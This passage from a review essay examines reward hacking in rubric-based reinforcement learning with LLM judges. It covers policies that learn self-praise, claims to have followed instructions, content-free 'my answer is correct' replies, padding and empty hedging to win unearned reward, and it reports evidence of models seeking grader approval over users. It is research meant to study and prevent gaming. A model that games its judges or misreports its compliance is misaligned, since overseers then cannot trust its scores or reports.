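| Same criteria, in groups that must be met together | 34.9 | 10,400 |
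| Same criteria, one overall mark | 36.7 | 10,700 |

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* concludes that the main problem is scoring answers by a weighted sum of the criteria, which lets an answer make up for a missed decision with easy points elsewhere. Making answers 42% shorter barely helped. Combining the same criteria differently recovered between a third and two fifths of the loss, even though the answers stayed long.

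The sum seems to explain the missed decisions, but not the length. Under both alternatives to a sum, answers were still more than three times as long as before training, so extra material must still have been raising the reward. The two explanations fit together fairly well: the rubrics' emphasis on what an answer includes makes answers longer, and the sum lets the additions make up for leaving out what matters most.

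The imbalance does not seem to fully explain the longer answers. Ryu and colleagues gave absence-based criteria more weight, and answers still averaged 9,106 characters. This may be because, when all 16 answers to a question are padded, they all fail the criterion against irrelevance, so its weight makes no difference to their advantages.

Answers don't seem to need all the extra length to meet the criteria. In *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation*, Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) trained a policy without a judge, to imitate a copy of the starting model that could see the rubric. With Qwen2.5-7B, this policy scored about as well as one trained with GRPO, and its answers were roughly half as long at their best checkpoint. But the GRPO policy was trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and the judge's errors may have caused some of the extra length.

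### Do essays suffer in the same way?

None of these experiments involved philosophy, and the results differed between writing and medicine. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also trained policies on writing tasks with the ordinary weighted sum. A model judge scored the answers on whether they addressed the main request first, suited the user, avoided useless or repeated material, and separated supported claims from uncertain ones. The average score fell by 28.9 points in medicine but rose by 16.0 in writing. In blind comparisons, two judges from different companies almost always preferred the trained writing policy.

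The paper does not establish the reason. Perhaps someone who asks for an essay wants a developed piece of writing, while a parent whose baby has a fever mainly needs to know what to do next. Padding could still increase the reward in writing, since adding unrequested material to answers from before training raised their scores. The added material also made more answers fail the check for useless or repeated text in writing than in any other domain.

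Judges can also disagree about whether the extra length is worth it. On the same 300 pairs of science answers, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained policy's answer in 262 pairs and the untrained model's in 3. GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model's answer in 151 pairs and the trained policy's in 15, and had no stable preference in the rest. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did detect the padding. When it checked separately for useless or repeated material, it passed at most 1% of the trained answers it had preferred.

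## Do hedging, eloquence and self-praise raise the score?

A policy might raise its score by changing only how it presents an answer, for example by praising the answer, hedging its claims or writing more eloquently. The evidence is strongest for self-praise, which several policies have learned during training. The evidence on hedging and eloquence comes mostly from fixed texts, which can show what judges prefer but not what a policy would learn from those preferences.

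### Adding a known bias to a judge

A judge has many preferences at once, and nobody can observe the true quality of an essay, so it's hard to tell which preference a policy is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, split the judge's score into three parts:

$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \epsilon$$

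Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's quality, $B$ is what the judge's biases add or subtract, and $\epsilon$ is random noise. Reward hacking means training raises $B$ but not $r_{\text{true}}$.

Their training environment, CHERRL, makes one bias visible by adding it on purpose:

$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{unbiased}} + \alpha\, b$$

One judge applies an ordinary rubric to produce $J_{\text{unbiased}}$, on a scale from 0 to 1. A second judge checks for a single feature, such as self-praise, and sets $b$ to 1 if it finds the feature and 0 if not. In the main experiments $\alpha$ was 0.5, a large bonus that would lift essay C in the earlier GRPO example from 0.3 to 0.8, level with the two best essays. The researchers train the policy on the biased score and track $J_{\text{unbiased}}$ separately. "Unbiased" means only that this score excludes the added bonus, since the first judge still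 has any biases it started with.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B in eight runs, one for each combination of four biases and two sets of prompts. They counted hacking as starting at the step where the bonus clearly affected the average reward and the feature had become common among the highest-scoring answers.

| Feature that earns the bonus | Hacking starts, instruction following | Hacking starts, medicine |
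|---|---|---|
| Certain words ("empower", "feel free") | Step 116 | Step 91 |
| Polite or reassuring closing | Not seen | Step 68 |
| Fixed three-part format | Step 301 | Not seen |
| Self-praise | Step 478 | Step 460 |

Self-praise took the longest to appear but did the most damage. The policy given a bonus for praising its own medical answers fell from 42.8 to 36.1 on HealthBench during training, while a policy trained without any added bias reached 47.4. On a test of instruction following, the self-praising policy fell from 31.7 to 23.7, while the unbiased policy rose to 33.3.

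Wang and colleagues also built a detector, a language-model agent that reads the training logs. It sees the prompts, rubrics, answers and total scores, but not how much of each score came from the bonus. It compares early answers with late ones, guesses the shortcut, counts how often it occurs and then searches for the step when it began to spread. The best version found hacking in all six runs that contained it and dated the start to within 20 steps on average. Most of that error came from the run with the format bias, which spread gradually. The average error for the other five was about 8 steps. A simpler monitor, which used the same model to read three answers at each of 16 fixed steps, missed the hacking in three of the six runs.

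At about five cents a run, the detector is cheap enough to use routinely. But all six test runs contained hacking, so the results don't show how often it would raise a false alarm. It can also misidentify the cause. A version with a different model dated the self-praise in medicine to within one step, but described it as a format template. The shortcuts were fairly easy to count because they were recurring phrases and layouts. Evasion may be harder to count, because an essay can avoid taking a position in different words each time.

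### Self-praise

CHERRL shows that a policy can discover a judge's preference for self-praise, but the researchers had built that preference into the judge. Ordinary judges seem to have it too. In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions, with a reward of 1 if the judge marked every criterion as met and 0 otherwise. In early experiments, the model began adding remarks such as "all instructions are followed", which misled the judge into giving it unearned rewards. Because a single failed criterion reduces the reward to 0, such a remark can secure the full reward by changing the judge's verdict on one doubtful criterion.

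He and colleagues trained the judge further on human verdicts. They also added two criteria to every rubric, one of which required answers to be free of artifacts such as very verbose self-evaluation. They report that these criteria fully addressed the problem, and that misleading or overlong answers tended to return without them. This evidence is qualitative, so it's unclear how often self-praise had raised the score or how much each remedy helped.

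*OPD Before RL* (2026) describes answers that claim to be correct or to satisfy the rubric, and warns that the judge can score them highly. Policies in Jia and colleagues' writing experiments and in the Meta and Yale experiment also praised or defended their own answers.

At the extreme, the claim to be correct is the whole answer. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a small model on mathematics problems, using judges that compared each answer with the known solution. Some of these judges often accepted answers that contained no mathematics at all. One such answer said only that the model had analysed the problem with its advanced algorithms and that the answer was correct. Lyu and colleagues predicted which trick a policy would exploit first from a quantity they call exposure:

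$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times f$$

$N$ is the number of answers per training step, $p$ is the share of the starting model's answers that use the trick, and $f$ is the share of those answers that the judge accepts. Exposure is therefore the expected number of rewards that answers using the trick earn per step at the start of training.

In all 12 main runs where a policy exploited its judge, the trick with the highest exposure became common first. The trick that the judge accepted most often came first in only six of them. In two further runs, a claim about advanced algorithms became common before a vague promise of a proof, although the judge accepted the claim 61% of the time and the promise 90% of the time. The starting model produced the claim several times as often as the promise. Testing the judge alone can therefore misidentify which trick a policy will learn first.

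Lyu and colleagues had to introduce these tricks by fine-tuning, because only 19 of the original model's 174,760 answers used any of the 14 tricks they studied. The policies exploited their judges only on hard problems, where a successful trick was often the only rewarded answer in its group and so got a large advantage. A demanding philosophy rubric might create similar conditions, since few honest essays would score well on it. The comparison is loose, however, because an essay can earn partial credit, while these answers were either right or wrong.

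Low exposure could also explain why self-praise took so long to appear in CHERRL, if Qwen3-4B rarely praised itself at first. Wang and colleagues instead argue that training for quality initially worked against self-praise, because in the first 60 steps the odds that an answer praised itself were about half as high for good answers as for the rest. The favoured words and closings were about equally common in good and bad answers, and they appeared much sooner. Both explanations could be true, and six runs are too few to separate them.

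### Hedging

Some qualifications improve a philosophical claim. Suppose an essay argues that you may break a promise in order to help a stranger only if the stranger is in serious danger and the person you made the promise to loses little. These conditions change the claim, because they rule out breaking a promise just to save a stranger a short walk. A critic can also attack them with a counterexample.

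Now suppose the essay concludes that it depends on the circumstances and that thoughtful people disagree. That conclusion is compatible with almost every position on promises, so no counterexample could count against it. If a judge rewards nuance without distinguishing empty hedges like this from claims that counterexamples could count against, the policy will probably learn to produce the empty hedges, which are easier to write.

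Phrases such as "I am unsure" lower the confidence expressed in a claim without changing the claim itself. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested how such phrases affect judges' verdicts on fixed answers. Most judges were biased against expressions of confidence or doubt, and more strongly against doubt. Training on their scores could therefore teach a policy to sound more certain than it should, whereas the usual worry is that it will learn to hedge too much.

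Essays by language models seem to contain a lot of empty hedging. *Saying More Than They Know* (Bakhshi, 2026) compared 75 argumentative essays by four recent models with 75 by human experts and 75 by non-experts. It distinguishes genuine markers of uncertainty, which tie a claim to evidence or limit its force, from "performed hesitancy", which only sounds uncertain.

| Measure | Experts | Non-experts | Models |
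|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine markers per sentence | 0.283 | 0.182 | 0.242 |
| Performed hesitancy per sentence | 0.057 | 0.058 | 0.114 |
| Essays that end on an open question | 2.7% | 8.0% | 24.0% |

These figures don't show that judge rewards caused the hedging. The prompt told the models, but not the human authors, to acknowledge a counterargument and engage honestly with uncertainty. Bakhshi thinks this instruction probably reduced performed hesitancy, but it could just as easily have produced it. Many of the human essays also came from magazines such as *Aeon* and *The New Yorker*, whose editors may cut empty hedges. A language model did the labelling, without a formal check against human labels.

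*Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) came close to testing how a judge would score an essay that refuses to take sides. The researchers collected questions on which people disagree, including moral dilemmas, and gave them to five models, among them GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku. When answering, a model could agree, disagree or call the question debatable. When judging, it compared two short answers, one for each side, and could declare a tie. All five models were less neutral as pairwise judges than as answerers.

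The results were less uniform when the judges scored each answer separately. Neutrality fell on controversial questions and matters of taste, but on moral dilemmas it fell for some models and rose for others. On questions with recorded human votes, the more decisive judges matched the split in human opinion less closely.

Radharapu and colleagues describe the judges as taking a stance. That may be too strong, because a judge can prefer the better argued of two answers without agreeing with it. The judges were also never given a balanced answer, since each text had to argue for one side and another model checked that it didn't concede to the other. A judge might rank a one-sided essay above a balanced one, but the experiment did not test this.

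A rubric can still reward covering both sides. Suppose the policy isn't shown the rubric, which is equally likely to contain the criterion "defends the view that the promise may be broken" or its opposite. An essay that commits to one view will meet the criterion half the time, while one that says something sympathetic about each might meet it every time if the judge is lenient. The judges in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments often accepted partial matches.

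*Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) trained models to predict what a person would say next in a conversation, with a small Qwen model as the judge. The models learned several tricks, one of which was to hedge by putting several possible replies in parentheses. This worked less well when the judge was Claude 4.5 Opus, which had no part in the training. The result is evidence that training against a judge can reward hedging, but predicting a reply is quite different from defending a thesis. A direct test would train a model to write essays for a judge, and count how many of its qualifications rule something out before and after training.

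### Eloquence

In Bakhshi's comparison, the models' essays contained an average of 7.1 groups of three parallel phrases, compared with 3.7 in the experts' essays, but fewer than half as many rhetorical questions. Rhetorical devices were also spread more evenly through the models' essays, which Bakhshi reads as a sign that the devices come from habit rather than the needs of the argument. Nobody scored these essays for quality, so we don't know whether the style would raise a judge's score.

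*This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) collected quality ratings from people rather than a judge model. Llama 3.1 405B, a model from 2024, took part in 100 six-turn Oxford-style debates against 20 experienced human debaters. Five people rated each debate without knowing which side was the model. They chose a winner and scored both sides from 0 to 100 on 11 dimensions of quality.

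The model generally scored higher than the humans on presentation, including clarity, confidence and formality. It scored about the same on most dimensions of substance, including convincingness, evidence and originality. It won 51.2% of the time and ranked sixth of the 21 debaters. The model generally wasn't rated more convincing than its opponents despite its better presentation, which suggests that polish alone didn't persuade people. But the same arguments might have done worse in plainer language, so this doesn't show that polish had no effect.

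Judge models may respond to style differently from people. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, judges that scored answers one at a time often gave opposing answers the same score when both were well written. Radharapu and colleagues conclude from reading the transcripts that these judges gave more weight to reasoning and presentation than to which side an answer took. A philosophy teacher might try to grade the same way, but the study doesn't separate reasoning from presentation, and a policy could learn to improve only presentation.

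Separating eloquence from the quality of the argument would require pairs of essays that make the same argument, one in plain prose and one in polished prose. Training on a judge that preferred the polished versions would show whether the policy learned to argue better or only to write more smoothly. The closest result in CHERRL comes from a bonus for polite closings, which the policy quickly learned to exploit in medicine. However, adding a friendly last sentence is much easier than writing eloquently.

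### Persuading people who can't check

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) makes the stronger claim that ordinary training on human feedback can make models more convincing to human evaluators without making them better at the task. The paper reports this result for both programming and answering questions about a long story, where the model chose between two answers and argued for its choice.

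Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the original paper's training code and found that it cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of examples no longer contained enough information to find the right answer. The policy could only guess on those examples. The reward model saw the question, the two answers and the argument, but none of the story, so it could only reward arguments that sounded right. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the policy gave the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

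They then gave both models the full story, switched to a newer Llama model and had the policy reason before answering. Training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment accuracy fell from about 52% to about 50%. When they kept the newer model but removed the story again, accuracy stayed close to chance. They report no reward hacking even then, but they count only cases where accuracy falls as reward rises, which excludes a policy that learned to sound better while still guessing.

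This is strong evidence against one of the paper's experiments. It doesn't settle the others, because Chandna and colleagues retrained only one version of the story task and didn't repeat the study with human evaluators. They found that the code also cut off about a third of the programming problems, but they didn't rerun that training. The paper's first author told them that leaving the story out of the reward model's input was deliberate, because human judges in earlier work hadn't seen the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues reply that the paper never mentions this choice, and that those judges had other ways to check an argument. They don't dispute the general point that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

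The flawed version of the story task may be more relevant to philosophy. A developer can fix that task by giving the reward model the story, but no text contains the right answer for an essay on promises, so a judge has to rely on the argument itself. It can still check whether the steps follow and whether the essay represents Kant fairly. But when it can't check a premise, it has to rely mostly on how plausible the premise sounds.

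A policy may also learn to seek the grader's approval in general. Højmark and colleagues tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training, and taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another. Later versions were more likely to do what the grader wanted. Because the researchers supplied the beliefs, the result doesn't show that a policy would work out a grader's preferences on its own. If it did, it could hedge or sound certain depending on the judge, and removing any single habit wouldn't stop it from seeking approval.

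## What reduces gaming, and at what cost?

Developers can make gaming harder by fixing the rubric, changing how the judge applies it, or changing how training uses the scores. These remedies are meant to stop the policy from learning a shortcut, whereas Wang and colleagues' detector finds one after it has spread. Most of the remedies have raised scores by a few points. The strongest evidence is for requirements that a program can check, such as word limits, but philosophical essays have few such requirements.

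### Repairing the rubric before training

A developer can look for loopholes before the policy does. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, use one language model in several roles to attack and repair each rubric:

1. An attacker writes an answer that should meet every criterion but fail the task, and names its flaw.
2. The judge grades the answer. The attack continues only if the answer gets full marks.
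3. A quality judge, which sees neither the criteria nor the scores, decides whether the flaw is real and serious.
4. A repair model revises the rubric. The revision stands only if the answer now loses marks and a reviewing model approves the new criteria.

The loop ends after seven rounds, or after three in a row without a change. In one example, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. It gets full marks until the repair adds the missing check.

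Averaged over nine test sets, the repaired rubrics gave the better of two answers the higher score 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written in one step and 71.7% when the attacker described possible flaws instead of writing an answer. In four of the sets, the preferred answer is objectively correct. The rubrics hardly grew during repair, so the improvement didn't come from simply adding criteria.

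*Chasing the Tail* (2025) focuses instead on the best answers, arguing that errors among high-scoring answers matter most because training moves the policy towards them. If a judge can't tell good essays from excellent ones, the policy gets no extra reward for writing excellent ones, whereas confusing terrible essays with bad ones does little harm once the policy writes neither. The method therefore collects strong answers, including some the policy didn't write, and has a model write criteria that distinguish between them.

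Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained small Qwen models on 2,000 chat prompts using each kind of rubric. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 preferred the trained seven-billion-parameter model's AlpacaEval answers to those of a fixed comparison model.

| Rubric used in training | Win rate | Win rate adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 27.7% | 28.9% |
| Written in one step | 32.9% | 30.2% |
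| *Chasing the Tail* | 40.0% | 31.9% |
| *Rubric Armor* | 39.6% | 33.6% |

The 12-point gain in *Chasing the Tail* shrinks to 3 points when adjusted for length, although the paper claims that rubric rewards are insensitive to irrelevant features of an answer by design. *Rubric Armor* keeps a little more after the adjustment, and it needs its extra model calls only once, before training.

### Adding criteria during training

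*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) draws new criteria from the policy's actual answers during training, whereas an attacker has to guess what the policy will do. At each training step, a model compares eight pairs of answers to the same prompt, each with one answer from the current policy and one from an earlier version. The model turns differences that the rubric doesn't cover into weighted criteria and merges duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria.

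One prompt is about how to test for carbon dioxide, and its rubric gives credit for mentioning that limewater turns milky. An answer that adds an irrelevant remark about solubility gets the same mark as one without it, but comparing the two answers can expose the padding.

The paper also gives a formal argument. Suppose an answer's true quality is a weighted sum of criteria, some of them missing from the rubric. Then the update that training makes, $g_{\text{rubric}}$, differs from the ideal one by at most

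$$\|g_{\text{true}} - g_{\text{rubric}}\| \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla \log \pi\|^2}\;\sum_{\text{missing}} |w_k|$$

The square root measures how strongly the policy's probabilities respond to changes in its parameters, and the sum is the total weight of the missing criteria. Finding a missing criterion lowers this limit, but inventing a wrong one doesn't. The assumption is also doubtful for essays, as the earlier example of misattribution showed.

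With Qwen2.5-7B, adding criteria in this way raised the AlpacaEval win rate to 55.0%, from 46.4% when training on human-written rubrics alone. The length-adjusted win rate rose from 28.0% to 30.4%, but the model scored 28.2% before training. On GPQA-Diamond, where the answers are known, accuracy rose from 36.2% to 38.1%, or about four questions out of 198. The method requires eight extra comparisons for every prompt at every step.

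*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) updates the rubric while training a model to write research reports from web searches. A rubric-writing model first searches for material on the question and uses it to write permanent criteria. At each training step, it reads the latest reports from the model being trained and adds positive criteria that reward new strengths and negative criteria that penalise tricks, such as copying sources word for word to make the citations look accurate. The code then deletes added criteria on which every report scores the same and, of the rest, keeps those with the widest spread of scores.

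The resulting model averaged 65.6 on four benchmarks, up from 53.9 before reinforcement learning. Training without the evolving criteria lowered scores by at most 2 points, so most of that gain didn't depend on them. People wrote or checked the benchmarks' rubrics, but models applied them. Shao and colleagues also found that a higher training reward didn't always mean a better benchmark score.

Shan and Shao warn that changing the rubric and the policy together can produce feedback loops in which the criteria drift from their original purpose. Keeping the initial criteria should limit this. Comparing essays also won't reveal an error they all share, such as the same misreading of Kant in every essay about promises.

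### Giving the judge tools

Language models count poorly when they can only read the text. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (Liu and Wang, 2026) presents ReVeR, whose judge can write and run short Python programs. One test prompt asks for advice on choosing a college and requires the letter p to appear at least 15 times. One answer has 16 p's and the other has 13. ReVeR's judge counted them and preferred the first answer in all six runs, while Rubric-ARM, a judge that only reads, preferred the second every time.

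ReVeR divides criteria into hard rules, which score 0 or 1, and principles, which score from 0 to 100. With $n$ principles, the reward is

$$S = \sum_{\text{hard rules}} s_i + \frac{1}{101\,n}\sum_{\text{principles}} s_j$$

The second term is always below 1, so an answer that meets one more hard rule than another scores higher, whatever its other qualities. Suppose the only hard rule is a limit of 1,000 words and the only principle is quality of argument. A dull essay within the limit that gets 20 for its argument scores 1.20. An excellent essay of 1,010 words that gets 95 scores 0.94.

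Liu and Wang trained the same Qwen model with several judges. Programs score the answers on IFEval, which tests instruction following, while a model judge picks the winners on Arena-Hard. The last column shows how many answers to IFEval's 541 prompts end with a claim to have followed the instructions.

| Training judge | IFEval | Arena-Hard | Claims of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 77.0 | 52.9 | 1 |
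| Rubric-ARM (reads only) | 73.8 | 62.0 | 56 |
| Rubric-RM (reads only) | 80.0 | 56.0 | 1 |
| ReVeR, two versions | 80.9–81.1 | 52.5–56.0 | at most 2 |

The Rubric-ARM policy got worse at following instructions while a model judge rated it much higher. Tools should protect against answers that praise themselves, because a program that counts words gives the correct count whatever the answer claims. Rubric-ARM has no tools, but neither does Rubric-RM, and the Rubric-RM policy didn't learn to praise its own answers. The lack of tools therefore can't be the only reason the Rubric-ARM policy did.

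*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses programs for part of the grading in image tasks. If a criterion concerns a checkable value, such as the time on a clock, a model extracts that value from the answer and a program compares it with the correct one. The extracting model never sees the correct value, so it can't copy that value. A judge grades the remaining criteria. An answer that clearly fails any essential criterion gets no reward.

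On answers designed to fool it, the grader gave undeserved credit 18.0% of the time with these safeguards, 21.2% without the program and 22.4% when the extracting model could see the correct value. On 15 visual benchmarks, most of them with known answers, policies trained with this grader beat policies trained only on final answers by 0.8 to 1.7 points on average. These are modest gains from a careful design, and none of the tasks involved writing an essay.

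Combining judges can remove only the errors that they don't share.

### Hiding part of the rubric

With a fixed rubric, a trick that satisfies one criterion earns reward at every step. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a random selection of criteria from the reward each time, always keeping at least three. All answers in a group are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable.

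Suppose the promise rubric has five equally weighted criteria and the code drops two. Essays B and C are equally thin, but B's tidy headings earn it the mark for organisation.

| Essay | Thesis | Opposing view | Reply | Example | Organised | Full score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 0.8 |
| B | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | 0.4 |
| C | Yes | No | No | No | No | 0.2 |

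Under the full rubric, the advantages are +1.34 for A, −0.27 for B and −1.07 for C, so B's headings let it avoid most of the penalty that C receives. If the code drops "example" and "organised", A scores 1 while B and C both score 1/3. The advantages become +1.41, −0.71 and −0.71, and B no longer benefits from its headings.

There are ten ways to keep three of the five criteria. Headings affect the score in only six of them, whereas A scores at least as high as B in all ten. A policy can therefore score well reliably by being broadly better, but not by using headings.

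The trick still raises the reward on average, though. Dropout shrinks the average value of headings and of every other strength by the same proportion, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. But dropout also makes an advantage that rests on one criterion noisier than one spread over several, and this may slow the policy in learning the trick. Yang, Guo and colleagues present this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

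They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to measure quality on separate benchmarks. These are its scores for the eight-billion-parameter policies:

| Training reward | Medicine, best | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, best | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About half the criteria dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

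Dropout slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. In science, stopping ordinary training at its best point would have produced a much better policy (67.5) than continuing with dropout (57.4). So dropout is most useful when developers don't know when to stop, and signals that could help them decide, such as Mahmoud and colleagues' self-internalization gap, may reduce the need for it.

Most of the set-ups had only one run. The largest gain in medicine was 3.0 points, for a four-billion-parameter policy that scored 26.2 with dropout and 23.2 without it. A second run of the same set-up with dropout scored 23.1. The 7-point gain in science is harder to attribute to chance.

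The method needs no extra judge calls, but dropping too many criteria can lower the score. In medicine, dropping 60% of them gave a slightly lower score than dropping none, perhaps because the remaining criteria covered too little. Near-duplicate criteria also make the method less effective. If two criteria both reward headings and the code drops each independently half the time, both disappear only a quarter of the time. A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops them together. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout, although the 2.8 is relative to the weaker of the two runs just described.

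Giving more weight to the criteria that best separate the answers lowered the medical score to 27.0, below the score with no remedy. Yang, Guo and colleagues suggest that these may be the criteria the policy is learning to game. This is in tension with *DR Tulu*, which keeps the criteria with the widest spread, although it also continually writes new ones.

### Penalising length

There is little evidence on how well penalizing long answers reduces padding. Yu and colleagues give no reward to any answer over a maximum length, but they don't report results without that rule. A cut-off also does nothing about padding in answers under the limit. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, halving the limit made answers much shorter but barely more appropriate.

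A gradual penalty would apply to every paragraph, including useful ones. In the earlier example, an extra paragraph added 0.02 to the score on average, so a penalty of 0.03 per paragraph would make such padding lower the score on average. But if the judge already gives full credit for a two-sentence reply to an objection, the same penalty would also discourage the policy from developing that reply properly, since the extra paragraph would lower the score by 0.03 without adding any credit. The right penalty depends on how much a useful paragraph improves the essay, which the rubric may not measure.

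ODIN (2024), which Yang, Guo and colleagues cite, instead separates length from the rest of a reward model's score. This requires training another reward model, and the part of its score that excludes length still has to reflect quality.

### Which remedies suit an essay?

Yu and colleagues insist that when a model extracts something from an answer for a program to check, it should be a value from the answer, never the model's own judgement. Few of the things that matter in an essay can be extracted as values.

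| Requirement | What a program can do | What the judge must decide |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1,000 words | Count the words | Nothing |
| Quotes Kant accurately | Compare the quotation with Kant's text | Whether the passage supports the essay's reading |
| Answers two objections | Very little | What counts as an objection, and as an answer |
| Contains no irrelevant consideration | Nothing | What bears on the thesis |

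The last requirement would do the most to stop padding, but it's also the hardest to check. In an essay on promises, a paragraph about lying might be a digression, or it might supply an analogy the argument depends on. The judge has to understand the argument to tell which, and it's uncertain whether it can.

Attack and repair has the same difficulty, because it depends on the quality judge. If the attacker submits an essay that refutes a crude version of Kant and the quality judge misses the flaw, the attack fails and the loophole stays. This is fairly likely when one model is both attacker and judge, since it will miss the same flaws in both roles. It may be worse if the quality judge rejects an unfamiliar but sound argument, because the repair can then add a criterion that penalises such arguments throughout training.

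Dropout works with any rubric, and some of its gains were on criteria like those for an essay. At the end of the main science runs, Claude marked 55.9% of the criteria asking for comparisons as met with dropout, and 41.9% without it. For criteria about limitations, the figures were 64.8% and 52.4%. But dropout only weakens tricks tied to particular criteria. If a sentence of self-praise makes the judge more lenient on all criteria, it raises the reward whichever ones remain.

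Most of these gains were also scored by another model. GPT-4.1 judged the policies in *Rubric Armor*, and Claude judged those in *Rubric Dropout*. Yang, Guo and colleagues say that their stronger judge is not ground truth. Liu and Wang's results show how much this can matter. Their policy that had learned to certify its own compliance gained nine points on the model-judged Arena-Hard, and only the program-checked test exposed the decline. No such test exists for the quality of a philosophical argument.

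## Does comparison with a reference answer penalise new arguments?

No program can check a philosophical argument, but a developer can give the judge a good answer to compare it with. This reference answer penalises new arguments if the judge checks an essay for the reference's points, because an argument that the reference lacks earns no credit. If the judge is instead asked whether the essay or the reference is better, it can give credit for a new argument.

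Suppose the prompt asks for objections to the thesis that one may break a promise in order to help a stranger, and the reference essay raises four:

1. The person who received the promise has made plans that depend on it.
2. Promises lose their value if people can break them whenever someone needs help.
3. Some stranger always needs help, so the thesis would excuse breaking any promise.
4. People who want to escape a promise will exaggerate the stranger's need.

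A model turns the reference answer's four objections into a rubric with four equally weighted criteria. One response ignores all four and raises a fifth, that only the person who received a promise can release the promiser from it, so the thesis lets the promiser make a decision that belongs to someone else. Even if this objection is decisive, the response scores 0 out of 4, and GRPO treats it as the worst in its group.

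| Response | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| One sentence on each of the four | 4/4 | +1.52 |
| Two of the four, well developed | 2/4 | +0.17 |
| One of the four, well developed | 1/4 | −0.51 |
| The new objection, well developed | 0/4 | −1.18 |

A more accurate judge wouldn't help, because none of the four listed objections is in the response.

Extracting a rubric is one of four common ways to use a reference.

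| Use of the reference | What earns the reward | What happens to the new objection |
|---|---|---|
| As an opponent | Beating it in a pairwise comparison | It can win |
| As the source of a rubric | Including its points | It scores 0 |
| As source material hidden from the policy | Meeting criteria that the judge checks against it | It scores 0 if the criteria list the source's points |
| As a target text | Reasoning that makes the text more probable | It earns little or nothing |

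### Beating the reference

In *Writing-RL*, Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) trained small models on long-form writing by having a judge compare each essay with a reference. A win earned 1, a tie 0.5 and a loss 0. The references came from the policy before training and from four stronger models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. One experiment varied only the quality of the references.

| References | Score on WritingBench |
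|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 83.71 |
| The policy's own essays | 86.80 |
| Essays by Qwen-Plus | 86.98 |
| Essays by DeepSeek-R1 | 86.15 |
| The best essay for each prompt | 82.51 |

Lei and colleagues report that weak references saturate the reward, because the policy soon beats them easily, while the best references make wins too rare to learn from. A group of essays that all win or all lose gives GRPO no training signal. If a policy beats its reference 5% of the time, about two-thirds of groups of eight essays contain no wins (0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66). At a 95% win rate, the same share contain only wins.

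The table supports the claim about strong references much better than the claim about weak ones. Training against the policy's own essays did almost as well as anything else. But training against the best references left the policy worse than it was before, which a lack of signal alone wouldn't explain. Perhaps many of the policy's rare wins against them were mistakes by the judge.

*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) describes the same problem in benchmarks that compare every model with one fixed opponent. When the opponent is OpenAI's o3, it beats all the other models on about 500 of 750 prompts, so those prompts don't help to rank them.

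*Writing-RL* starts each prompt with its weakest reference and moves to a stronger one whenever the policy's response beats the current one. This raised the average score on three writing benchmarks from 82.17 to 84.49, compared with 83.41 without this schedule. Training the model to imitate the high-quality references gave 82.00, slightly below the starting score. People comparing essays on 100 prompts also preferred the policies trained with reinforcement learning to the best imitation-trained models.

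This reward doesn't require an essay to share points with its reference, so the response with the new objection could win. It could also lose unfairly, since a judge that has just read four objections may rate a response with only one as incomplete. *Writing-RL* doesn't measure how often this happens.

*R²-Write* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three-level reward but also gives the judge a rubric. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the criteria for each prompt, some covering the key information the prompt called for and others general qualities such as fluency and creativity. Training Qwen3-8B on pairwise comparisons raised its WritingBench score from 71.84 to 78.42, while training on pointwise scores raised it only to 73.42.

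Most of the full method's gain came from imitation. Training on examples of a writer criticising and revising its own drafts brought the model to 80.71, and reinforcement learning then raised this to 83.80. The reinforcement learning stage also rewarded revisions in the model's reasoning. A revision earned +1 if it addressed a real problem, fitted the rubric and appeared in the final answer, and −1 otherwise. A model that added the fifth objection while revising might therefore lose reward if the judge rated it as not fitting the rubric.

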